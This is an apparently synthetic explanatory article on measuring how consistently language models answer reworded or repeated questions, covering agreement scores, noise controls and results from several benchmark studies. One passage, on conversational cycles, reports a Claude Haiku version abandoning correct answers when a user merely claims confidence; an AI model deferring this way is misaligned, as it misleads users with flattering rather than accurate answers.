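# Consistency across paraphrases and repeated cycles as a measure of internal coherence in language models

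## What is compared and how agreement is scored

A language model can give different answers to what a human reader would consider the same question. Consistency testing measures how often this happens by asking the model a question in several wordings, or asking it repeatedly, and comparing the answers. The comparison needs no answer key, so it also works on questions that nobody has settled. Whether a consistent model is more likely to be right is a separate and harder problem.

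Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) presented an early version of the test in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns covering 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or the network that first showed a television series. A model of that period, such as Google's BERT, had to complete both "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". It counted as consistent if it filled in the same name both times, even if the name was wrong. The researchers scored accuracy separately.

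A paraphrase set is a group of wordings that all ask for the same information. A cycle is one pass of a repeated procedure, such as asking a question again or translating a text into another language and back. A consistency score is any number that measures how far a model's outputs agree across wordings or cycles, computed without using the correct answer.

### Answers, probabilities and hidden states

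A prompt is the text a user gives a model. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely sampling is to pick less probable tokens, and temperature 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding.

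With sampling, a prompt x leads to a distribution over answers, which Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, write as P(Y | x). An experimenter can estimate this distribution by repeating the prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears. Wu and colleagues drew 30 answers per question, after a trial in which the estimates settled after about 20 answers.

A language model passes the prompt through a stack of layers to produce its output probabilities. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state (also activation or internal representation). These numbers are unlabeled, so researchers train a probe to read a property from them. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and outputs, say, "true" or "false" for the statement in the prompt. If a probe succeeds, the hidden state contains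 the information, but the model may not use it.

A model can be consistent across wordings in the answers it gives, the probabilities it assigns, and its hidden states. It can easily be consistent at one of these levels but not another. If one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55, the greedy answers match although the probabilities differ widely. A change from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the answer while barely changing the probabilities. Two wordings consist of different tokens, so their hidden states will practically never match exactly, and their agreement is always a matter of degree.

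A survey by Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, made a similar division into response, decoding and latent consistency. Their middle level concerns the tokens that different decoding rules pick, rather than the probabilities themselves. To illustrate the scheme they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to count the full stops in a short string of punctuation:

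- At the response level, five sampled answers with written-out reasoning came to 5, 3, 3, 3, 3.
- At the decoding level, five decoding rules gave 4, 4, 3, 4, 4.
- At the latent level, they silenced all but one attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) in a chosen layer and noted the most probable token. From the lowest layer to the highest this gave 0, 0, 5, 4, 4, 4.

Liang and colleagues call the pattern an hourglass, narrow in the middle and wide at both ends. One question and a handful of samples are weak evidence for that. Four out of five answers agree at the response level and four out of five at the decoding level, so by that count the middle is no narrower. The more interesting result is that the model was equally consistent at both levels but favored a different answer at each.

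### Invariance and logical coherence

"Consistency" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2019 onwards and finds definitions that cover very different behaviour and sometimes contradict each other. The most important distinction is between invariance and logical coherence. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the wording of the input changes but its meaning does not. Logical coherence means that answers to different statements fit together. For example, a model should not affirm both a claim and its negation, and if it affirms that A is taller than B and that B is taller than C, it should also affirm that A is taller than C.

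A model can be consistent when a question is merely reworded but much less so when the change involves a logical step. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) built 350 families of five questions each. Some questions in a family differ only in wording. Others involve a logical step, such as the contrapositive, which turns "if it rained, the street is wet" into "if the street is not wet, it did not rain". Surface rewording left 94 to 100% of answers consistent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 72.4% of contrapositives and 84.6% of double negations. It answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but only 60.3% of whole families were consistent. Part of that drop comes from the scoring rule, since one inconsistent answer makes the whole family count as inconsistent. But o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step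 reasoning, reached 96.9% under the same rule.

A model can also violate some other coherence rules more often than it violates paraphrase invariance. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested GPT-4 at temperature 0 with a prompt meant to improve its handling of negation. GPT-4 seriously violated the negation rule in 2.9% of cases, paraphrase invariance in 17.3%, and Bayes' rule (which ties conditional probabilities together) in 68.6%. A paraphrase score is therefore weak evidence of coherence in the wider sense, because it covers only the simplest requirement for a coherent set of beliefs.

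### Kinds of cycle

Repetition comes in several forms, and they differ in what one pass hands on to the next.

Each independent repeat starts from a blank conversation, so the answers are separate draws from one distribution. How well they agree depends heavily on the sampling temperature. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can artificially inflate inconsistency, because it leads the model to produce tokens it normally would not.

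When a model answers in sequence, its earlier answers stay in the prompt, so agreement may come from copying them. Belief drift may also occur, meaning that the answer probabilities shift systematically from one repeat to the next without new information.

In a conversation, a model may change its answer in response to text that someone else has added. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed 98% of the answers it had given without visible working when the user said they were fairly confident. In response to that claim, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. When the user only expressed doubt, it gave up wrong answers more often, by 17.5 points. A low consistency score across turns can therefore reflect either harmful deference or useful correction.

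A round trip converts a text and then converts it back, for example from English to French to English. The result is compared with the starting text, which it should match. In repeated rewriting, each output becomes the next input, with no inverse step, so small changes can accumulate over many passes.

The formulas below work for any list of answers, but they estimate a fixed answer distribution only for independent repeats. In the other kinds of cycle, the distribution may change from one answer to the next.

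### Three ways to score a set of answers

We sort n answers to one question into groups by meaning. Group a contains n(a) answers, and its share of the total is p(a) = n(a)/n.

Mode agreement is the share of the most common answer:

M = max p(a)

Flouro and Chadwick (2026) call this score "paraphrase consistency" in *Hallucinations Live in Variance* and compute it with greedy decoding for every wording. It ranges from 1/n, when all n answers differ, to 1, when they all match.

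Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that match. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and so

A = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the groups. Elazar and colleagues scored their patterns this way. A close relative appears in Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, who compute 1 − Σ p(a)², the chance that two randomly drawn wordings get different labels. Their formula allows the same wording to come up twice, and a wording always agrees with itself. For a 3–2 split among five answers this gives an agreement of 0.52, where distinct pairs give 0.40. The gap closes as n grows, but most paraphrase sets are small, and figures from the two formulas do not compare directly.

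Answer entropy measures how widely the answers scatter:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is 0 bits when all answers agree and log₂ n when all n differ, which is 2.32 bits for five answers. A 3–2 split has 0.97 bits. Unlike mode agreement, entropy and pairwise agreement depend on whether the minority answers match each other. If the two minority answers in that split differ instead, mode agreement stays at 0.60, pairwise agreement drops from 0.40 to 0.30, and entropy rises to 1.37 bits.

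All three scores depend on deciding which answers mean the same thing. This is easy for single letters or numbers, once 0.25 and 1/4 count as equal. For free text, someone has to judge whether the meanings match. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy for this purpose, which measures entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning instead of over strings. Some questions also have several right answers. A model asked twice for a neighbour of Greece may correctly answer Albania once and Bulgaria once. Elazar and colleagues therefore left such relations out of their consistency score.

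Chance inflates raw agreement when there are few options. Answering yes-or-no questions by coin flip gives an expected pairwise agreement of 0.50. Kappa statistics correct for this by taking (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), where "expected" is the agreement that chance would produce. The correction can be large. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), answers to five paraphrases of moral dilemmas had a pairwise agreement of 0.81 but a kappa of 0.56.

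Some published measures with "consistency" in their name require knowing the correct answers. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, define theirs as the probability that a model is right on both of two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of correct answers within one paraphrase set, this probability is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all sets. Models with the same accuracy can therefore score differently. A model with 80% accuracy scores 1 if it gets four fifths of the problems right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording. It scores 0.68, the lowest value possible at that accuracy, if it gets four fifths of the wordings right on every problem.

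Srikanth and colleagues used two-option tasks, where any two wrong answers to a question are the same. Wrong answers to open questions can differ. Five different wrong answers have a mode agreement of only 0.20, but they agree perfectly in correctness because all five are labeled "wrong". Faghih and colleagues compare these labels on their factual questions, so their figures there don't show whether a model switches between different wrong answers. *RoParQ* (2025) also uses the answer key in its score. It measures the spread of accuracy across paraphrases of each question, averages this over the questions, and takes the negative logarithm.

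### What agreement implies about correctness

One strict link between consistency and correctness exists, and it takes two lines to derive. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer. Then all correct answers are the same answer and fall into one group. No group is larger than the largest group, so

share correct ≤ mode agreement.

The same holds for averages over many questions. If a model's mode agreement is 0.70, at least 30% of its answers are wrong, and we can know this without knowing any of the right answers. Mode agreement sets no lower bound on accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer to a question every time and so have full agreement with zero accuracy.

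An invented example with three questions, each in five wordings, shows both sides:

| Question | Answers | Mode agreement | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | five right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | three right, two sharing one wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 3 | five identical wrong answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

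On the first two questions, accuracy equals mode agreement, as it does whenever the most common answer is correct. The entire gap between mode agreement (0.87) and accuracy (0.53) comes from question 3, where the model makes a stable error, meaning it gives the same wrong answer across wordings or cycles. No score computed only from the model's answers can distinguish question 3 from question 1.

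Models sometimes give the same wrong answer across paraphrases. Flouro and Chadwick compressed Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, by removing about a third of its parameters. When asked for the largest planet in ten wordings, the original model gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and other answers, for a mode agreement of 0.20. The compressed version answered "the largest planet is the sun" six times, which raised mode agreement to 0.60 even though the answer was wrong. A clearer example is a baseline from Elazar and colleagues that ignores the question's subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation, which makes it 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate.

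The bound also fails if the scoring splits correct answers into separate groups, for instance by treating "Jupiter" and "It is Jupiter" as different strings. A model could then be right every time with a mode agreement well below 1.

Researchers who want to use agreement as a warning sign for errors usually measure how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *Semantic Uncertainty* notes that a random score gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. The direction reverses for an uncertainty score such as entropy, so *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) defines AUROC as the chance that a failure gets the higher value.

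AUROC is the area under a curve. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes drawing this curve by choosing a threshold, accepting every answer that scores above it, and recording the fraction of correct answers and the fraction of wrong answers accepted. Moving the threshold from highest to lowest traces the curve. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a score that gives 0.91 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, even though 0.90 would not look like a sign of a wrong answer.

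When each question gets a single agreement score, it also needs a single correctness label. Wu and colleagues call a question correct if the model gets it right in at least half of the trials. By that rule, questions 1 and 2 in the table are correct and question 3 is wrong. Question 1 ties with question 3 on mode agreement and question 2 scores lower than question 3, so the AUROC is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, which is worse than guessing. Three questions prove nothing about real models, but they show how much a single stable error can lower the AUROC, since it ranks at the top for agreement.

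### Two controls

A consistency score means little without two comparisons.

One control is to repeat the identical prompt. If five wordings produce two different answers, but five copies of one wording do too, the rewording may have had no effect. Flouro and Chadwick hold that greedy decoding makes this control unnecessary, because it removes sampling noise and leaves only disagreement that comes from inside the model. But results from commercial services can vary even at temperature 0. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three hosted models 150 tasks, each requiring a correctly formed call to a software function, and ran every task ten times at that setting. Depending on the model, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks switched between pass and fail at least once.

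Chen and colleagues then made harmless edits to the prompts, such as collapsing white space or adding a generic instruction, and report that the spread from these edits was 11 to 58 times the spread from reruns. This ratio is misleading because the two spreads measure different things. The rerun figure is the spread of the total score over 150 tasks, in which a change on one task almost disappears, while the figure for the edits is the spread of task-by-task differences. A fairer comparison uses the share of tasks on which two runs differ, which can be calculated from the published numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, that share is about 0.1% between reruns and typically 2.7% between edited prompts. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it is about 1.2% between reruns and 3.5% between edited prompts. For Llama 3.3 70B, it is about 1% for both, so the edits changed that model's results no more than rerunning the same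 prompt did.

Newer work sets the threshold for a real difference before comparing results. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, ran each model three times per condition and found a standard deviation σ of 0.70 percentage points. A real difference between two single runs therefore has to exceed 1.96 × σ × √2, or about 1.9 points. GPT-6 Astra varied the least, and Kimi K3 varied so much that a single run was uninformative. The same check is needed when a second model decides which answers are equivalent. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a model acting as judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0.

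The score itself can also control for noise. Wu and colleagues sample one batch of answers to the original prompt and another to the same prompt with a neutral sentence added at the start. To get a distance between the batches, they add up the agreement within each batch and subtract twice the agreement between them. If a model's answers split 3–2 in the same way on both prompts, the distance is near zero, given enough samples, because the added sentence has changed nothing. Pairwise agreement over the pooled answers would score the same model as inconsistent.

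The other control uses prompts with similar wording but a different meaning, which should lower the score. The baseline that always names the most common answer passes every paraphrase test, but it also names the same network when *Seinfeld* replaces *Homeland* in the prompt, so its score does not fall. This control matters even more for hidden states, because two sentences that share most of their words may have similar hidden states whatever they mean. The contrast sentences should share about as many words with the original as the paraphrases do. "What is the largest moon?" is a useful contrast for "What is the largest planet?", but a question about French cheese is not, because almost any similarity measure would separate it from the original.

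## One question in several wordings: how often answers change

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, their collection of fill-in-the-blank patterns, by taking some patterns from two earlier collections, finding others in Wikipedia sentences and writing the rest themselves. Graduate students compared a sample of the paraphrases with the original patterns and confirmed that 95.5% had the same meaning.

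The seven models tested in 2021 often changed their answers when the wording changed. BERT-large, the most consistent, gave matching answers on 61.1% of pairs of wordings, even though it chose only from a list of objects that fit the relation. It completed 48.1% of facts correctly in the original wording, but only 29.5% in every wording. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, "was born in" produced Amsterdam, the correct answer, while "is native to" produced Madagascar and "-born person" produced Luxembourg.

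BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 65.2% of pairs for facts it got right in at least one wording, and in 48.1% of pairs for facts it never got right. Even its wrong answers were often consistent. For example, it named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger in response to three different wordings.

### Stable averages, unstable questions

BERT fills in single words, so ParaRel's results are weak evidence about models that write whole answers. Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested 13 models that do, from Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1. They drew questions from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions many people get wrong), GSM8K (school math word problems), and MATH-500 (harder math problems). All models used greedy decoding.

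Each paraphrase went through four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the question, following a cue such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a polite tone".
2. A program discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checked that both versions asked for the same thing.
4. A smaller model, trained to recognize when one sentence follows from another, checked that each version implied the other.

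Five people then looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 92 to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

Averaging over the wordings usually moved a model's accuracy by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Answers to individual questions were much less stable. The researchers labeled each factual answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained at least two different labels.

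The results for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA show how both findings can hold at once. These counts follow from the published percentages for its 385 questions:

| Label | Original wording | Majority vote across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 (16.9%) | 65 (16.9%) |
| Incorrect | 126 (32.7%) | 111 (28.8%) |
| Not attempted | 194 (50.4%) | 209 (54.3%) |

Accuracy stayed the same at 65 correct answers, but the model lost 22 of them and gained 22 others. Another 45 questions switched between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which does not affect accuracy. In total, 89 questions (23.1%) changed their label, but only about half of them changed between correct and not correct.

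Refusing to answer can also make a model look consistent. On SimpleQA, Qwen-2.5 7B left 97.1% of the original questions unattempted and changed its label on 1.8%, the lowest rate of all. GPT-4.1 left 11.7% unattempted and changed its label on 13.9%, but it was far more useful, with 38.3% correct compared with Qwen's 0.4%.

For the math problems, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers, which shows whether a model switches between different wrong answers. Qwen-3 0.6B had a mode agreement of 84.0% on GSM8K when all wrong numbers counted as the same answer, and 66.7% when different numbers counted as different answers. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 94.7% and 93.6%. The weak model's wrong answers mostly differed from one another, and labeling answers only as right or wrong had hidden much of this variation.

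### Right at least once and right every time

A paraphrase set gives two further measures of accuracy. One is the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, and the other is the share that it gets right in at least one. On TruthfulQA they lie far apart:

| Model | Right in every wording (%) | Right in the original wording (%) | Right in at least one wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
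| Qwen-3 1.7B | 7.0 | 16.9 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.1 | 28.8 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.8 | 52.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2 | 56.6 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 76.3 | 85.7 |

The figures for GSM8K are less certain, because the study's tables give GPT-4.1 two different values for "right in every wording", 70.0% and 87.2%.

Faghih and colleagues interpret the right-hand column as latent knowledge, meaning facts that the model has stored but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that a free-form question has so many possible answers that a model is very unlikely to guess the right one. Someone who knew only that the capital of France is a city would still have thousands to choose from.

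This argument assumes that a guess could be anything. A model that has not learned where a composer was born will more likely switch between a few plausible cities, and nine wordings give it nine tries. If each try had an independent 10% chance of being right, the model would be right at least once on 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% of such questions. Answers to similar wordings are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be substantial.

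The study's results are consistent with guessing but don't prove it. Among questions that GPT-3.5 failed to answer correctly in the original wording, it got 40.0% right in some other wording on TruthfulQA but only 7.5% on SimpleQA. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 44.8% and 20.4%. Many TruthfulQA questions are about whether a popular belief is true, which leaves few plausible answers, while SimpleQA questions require particular names and dates. Guessing would produce this difference, but so would latent knowledge, since training data probably contains more about popular beliefs than about obscure facts. A better test would count how often the most plausible wrong answer appears in response to at least one wording. If the right answer appears no more often than that, its appearance is little evidence of latent knowledge.

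The gap between the outer columns also depends on the number of wordings. Adding a wording can only raise the share of questions answered correctly at least once and lower the share answered correctly every time. Studies that use different numbers of wordings will therefore report different gaps for the same model.

Faghih and colleagues then tried to recover the latent knowledge by having models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. They report that six of seven models answered a larger share of questions correctly on a subset of SimpleQA. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of all questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it attempted most of the questions it had previously declined. Among the questions it attempted, the share it answered correctly fell from 19% to 15%.

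Four of the other models also gave many more wrong answers for every extra right one. But GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong ones by only 0.2, which does look like better retrieval. GPT-4o, the one model that did not improve by this measure, became more cautious and gave fewer answers, both right and wrong.

### XParaCon and training for agreement

*RoParQ* measures stability on multiple-choice questions with a score called XParaCon. Every question comes in three wordings: the original, a rewrite by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a rewrite by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answers each wording eight times, with the options in a different random order each time, so every wording gets an accuracy between 0 and 1. If s is the standard deviation of a question's three accuracies, then over n questions

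XParaCon = −log₂(Σ s / n)

A higher score means more consistent accuracy, and one extra point means that the average spread has halved. An invented example with three questions shows the calculation:

| Question | Accuracy in the three wordings | s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The average spread is 0.236/3 = 0.079, which gives a score of 3.67. Without question 3, the average would be 0.118 and the score 3.08. So the model scores better because the test includes a question it always gets wrong. A model that fails every question in every wording has a spread of zero and an infinite score, as does a model that never makes a mistake.

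This limitation affects comparisons between real models. On the math questions, the small model Mistral-7B scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B (2.73 versus 1.92), even though it answered far fewer correctly (34.4% versus 73.8%).

The choice of questions also puts Llama-3.1-8B at a disadvantage. *RoParQ* kept a question only if this model answered at least one wording correctly in all eight option orders and failed to do so on at least one other wording. This left 10,274 of 31,610 candidates, about a third. Because the benchmark contains only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B is unstable, the model's low score is weak evidence of how it would compare with other models on ordinary questions.

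Minjoon Choi, who built the benchmark, then fine-tuned three small models on it, which means training them further on a narrower task. The training told a model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, and check that it would choose the same option for both. The results on held-out questions were:

| Model | Subject | Accuracy before → after | XParaCon before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 0.781 → 0.798 | 2.186 → 2.629 |
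| Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 0.738 → 0.685 | 1.924 → 2.316 |
| Mistral-7B | General knowledge | 0.697 → 0.735 | 2.663 → 2.854 |
| Mistral-7B | Math | 0.344 → 0.405 | 2.728 → 2.617 |
| Qwen3-4B | General knowledge | 0.802 → 0.821 | 2.848 → 2.920 |
| Qwen3-4B | Math | 0.942 → 0.951 | 4.489 → 4.856 |

Consistency rose in five of the six cases. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on general knowledge, but part of that gain may come from how the questions were selected. They are questions that this exact model answered inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would reduce the number it answers inconsistently. The other two models do not have this problem, and they gained 0.19 and 0.07. On math, Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent but less accurate, and Mistral-7B did the opposite.

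Elazar and colleagues had already found that training can make a model more consistent but much less accurate. They trained BERT-base to give similar probabilities for all paraphrases of a pattern, alongside its normal training in filling in missing words. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% on relations that were not part of the training, and accuracy rose slightly, from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they trained the model only for agreement, without the normal training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, which is worse than always naming the most common answer.

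### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models usually change their answers less, though the effect is uneven. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3, each with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The table gives the percentage of questions whose label on the original wording differed from the majority label, first without thinking and then with it:

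| Parameters | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 9.1 → 28.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 21.8 → 13.7 |
| 4 billion | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 20.3 → 18.8 |
| 8 billion | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 16.3 → 20.2 |
| 14 billion | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 16.3 → 19.2 |
| 32 billion | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 15.0 → 20.5 |

Without thinking, answers on TruthfulQA and GSM8K become more stable as model size increases up to 14 billion parameters, then slightly less stable at 32 billion. Thinking makes answers more stable at every size on these two benchmarks, but on SimpleQA it makes four of the six models less stable. Reasoning can correct a calculation but can't supply a fact the model never learned. None of these models gets more than 5% of SimpleQA right with or without thinking, so nearly all the changes there are between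 a wrong answer and no answer.

The TruthfulQA results without thinking cover 343 to 388 questions, depending on the model, but those with thinking cover only 226 to 293. If the questions missing from the thinking results were harder to answer or to grade, part of the apparent benefit of thinking comes from leaving them out.

Other results show that size is an unreliable guide to consistency. In *RoParQ*, Llama-3.1 scored 2.19 on general knowledge with 8 billion parameters, 3.22 with 70 billion and 3.27 with 405 billion. The increase from 8 to 70 billion looks large partly because *RoParQ* used the 8-billion model to select the questions. On math, the 4-billion Qwen3 model scored 4.49, higher than the 30-billion Qwen3 model's 4.03.

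### Did the paraphrases change the meaning?

A changed answer is a fault only if the rewording kept the question's meaning. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) study models that grade the text of other models. They withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after reviewers examined it. One of its defects was a reworded instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every model look less consistent than it was.

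The Maryland paraphrases are much better than that, but human annotators still disagreed with the pipeline on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs. Each GSM8K question had about eight paraphrases, and one faulty paraphrase can be enough to produce conflicting labels. If each paraphrase had an independent 7.6% chance of being faulty, 47% of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924⁸). The real share is probably lower, since faults are likely to cluster on questions that are hard to reword.

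The GSM8K accuracies fit this explanation. Averaged over wordings, accuracy fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, and strong models lost about as much as weak ones. GPT-4.1-mini lost 5.3 points and Qwen-3 0.6B lost 4.4. But GPT-4.1-mini's majority-vote accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. A few faulty paraphrases would have this effect, because they would lower every model's average by a few points but be outnumbered by sound paraphrases in the majority vote.

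Memorization could also explain the drop, since the benchmarks are public and models may have seen the original wordings in training. Faghih and colleagues doubt that this explains their results overall, because models also often get the original wording wrong and a paraphrase right.

They also repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, which required OpenAI's GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase as well. Agreement with the human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The share of questions with a changed label then moved as follows:

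| Model | Original filter (%) | Stricter filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7 | 18.8 |

The researchers conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter. This is clearly right for the weak models, but the stricter filter removed half of the instability for GPT-4.1-mini and a third for GPT-4.1. These rates are based on a few dozen questions at most, and a stricter filter may also tend to keep paraphrases that are close to the original wording. Even so, flaws in the test may account for a larger share of the apparent inconsistency in better models.

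### Did the grading miss correct answers?

Rigid grading can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. A program that checks only for the letter "B" will mark a model wrong when it writes out the correct option in words. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such grading accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. The versions varied the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the options, but not the question itself.

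The most striking case is Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on a set of school science questions. The usual automatic method compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options and ignored what it would write. By that method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model checked the written answers against the answer key, the standard deviation dropped to 0.5 points. A careful program could check written answers as well as a model. On math problems, where the program recognized equivalent expressions, rankings based on the program's checks and the model's checks were almost equally consistent across versions.

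But these are again averages over many questions, and averages were stable in the Maryland study too. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 versions. All 12 answers received the same verdict on 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability, but the other 27% switched between right and wrong even with human graders. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 48% switched. Their study makes a strong case that bad grading exaggerated the swings in average accuracy, but it does not show that answers to individual questions are stable.

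Rewording can also change the form of an answer. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five small models from 2025 150 requests, each with five rewordings. Where the original asked for a bare label or a single option, the rewordings often led the models to reply in conversational prose, even at temperature 0. Only about 22% of the responses to these reworded requests still contained the correct label as a whole word. The rest, by Liu and Meng's account, were outside the set of permitted answers, and a program that looks for exact matches would count them as wrong regardless of their content.

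But the requested format can also affect the substance of an answer. In *The Format Tax* (2026), every open-weight model tested was less accurate on average when the prompt asked for a particular output format. Recent closed models were largely unaffected. *When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues) found that minor formatting changes altered even GPT-4o's predictions. A paraphrase experiment therefore needs to keep the format instructions fixed and reword only the question, so that it doesn't mix the effects of format and wording.

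A model used as a grader is itself sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two graders the same comparisons under two equivalent instructions, with 20 trials each. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10.

Bellibatlu and colleagues examined the same problem on a much larger scale, with 25 graders and 880 items, and they separated the effect of wording from random noise. Each grader judged an item four times: twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. The cost of rewording is then

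cost = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

The subtraction makes a very noisy grader look robust, because its answers already vary so much between repeats that rewording can hardly lower agreement further. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from cases where agreement between repeats is below 0.90. Even with those cases excluded, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss was large enough to matter by a threshold they had set. Graders were least stable when rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Within a family of models, the number of parameters did not predict stability.

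This leaves some doubt about the factual part of the Maryland study, where four models graded the answers. A grader may treat two phrasings of the same answer differently, which then looks like a change in the tested model. Faghih and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting a label only when at least three of the four graders agreed, including both OpenAI graders. Their GSM8K results are stronger evidence because the answers are numbers, which a program can compare after converting them to a standard form. Weak models still changed their label on 10 to 18% of those questions.

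Open-ended requests have no right answer, so researchers often measure how similar the answers are to each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to paraphrases of a request also shared whole phrases.

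A similarity of 0.8 between answers to two paraphrases does not establish that the model gave the same answer twice, because two answers can look similar simply by addressing the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

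### Models from 2026

Most of the figures above come from models that were no longer the strongest by 2026, and the evidence on newer models is limited. Gu and Chen's high scores for surface rewording suggest that such rewording now causes few problems on questions a model can answer easily.

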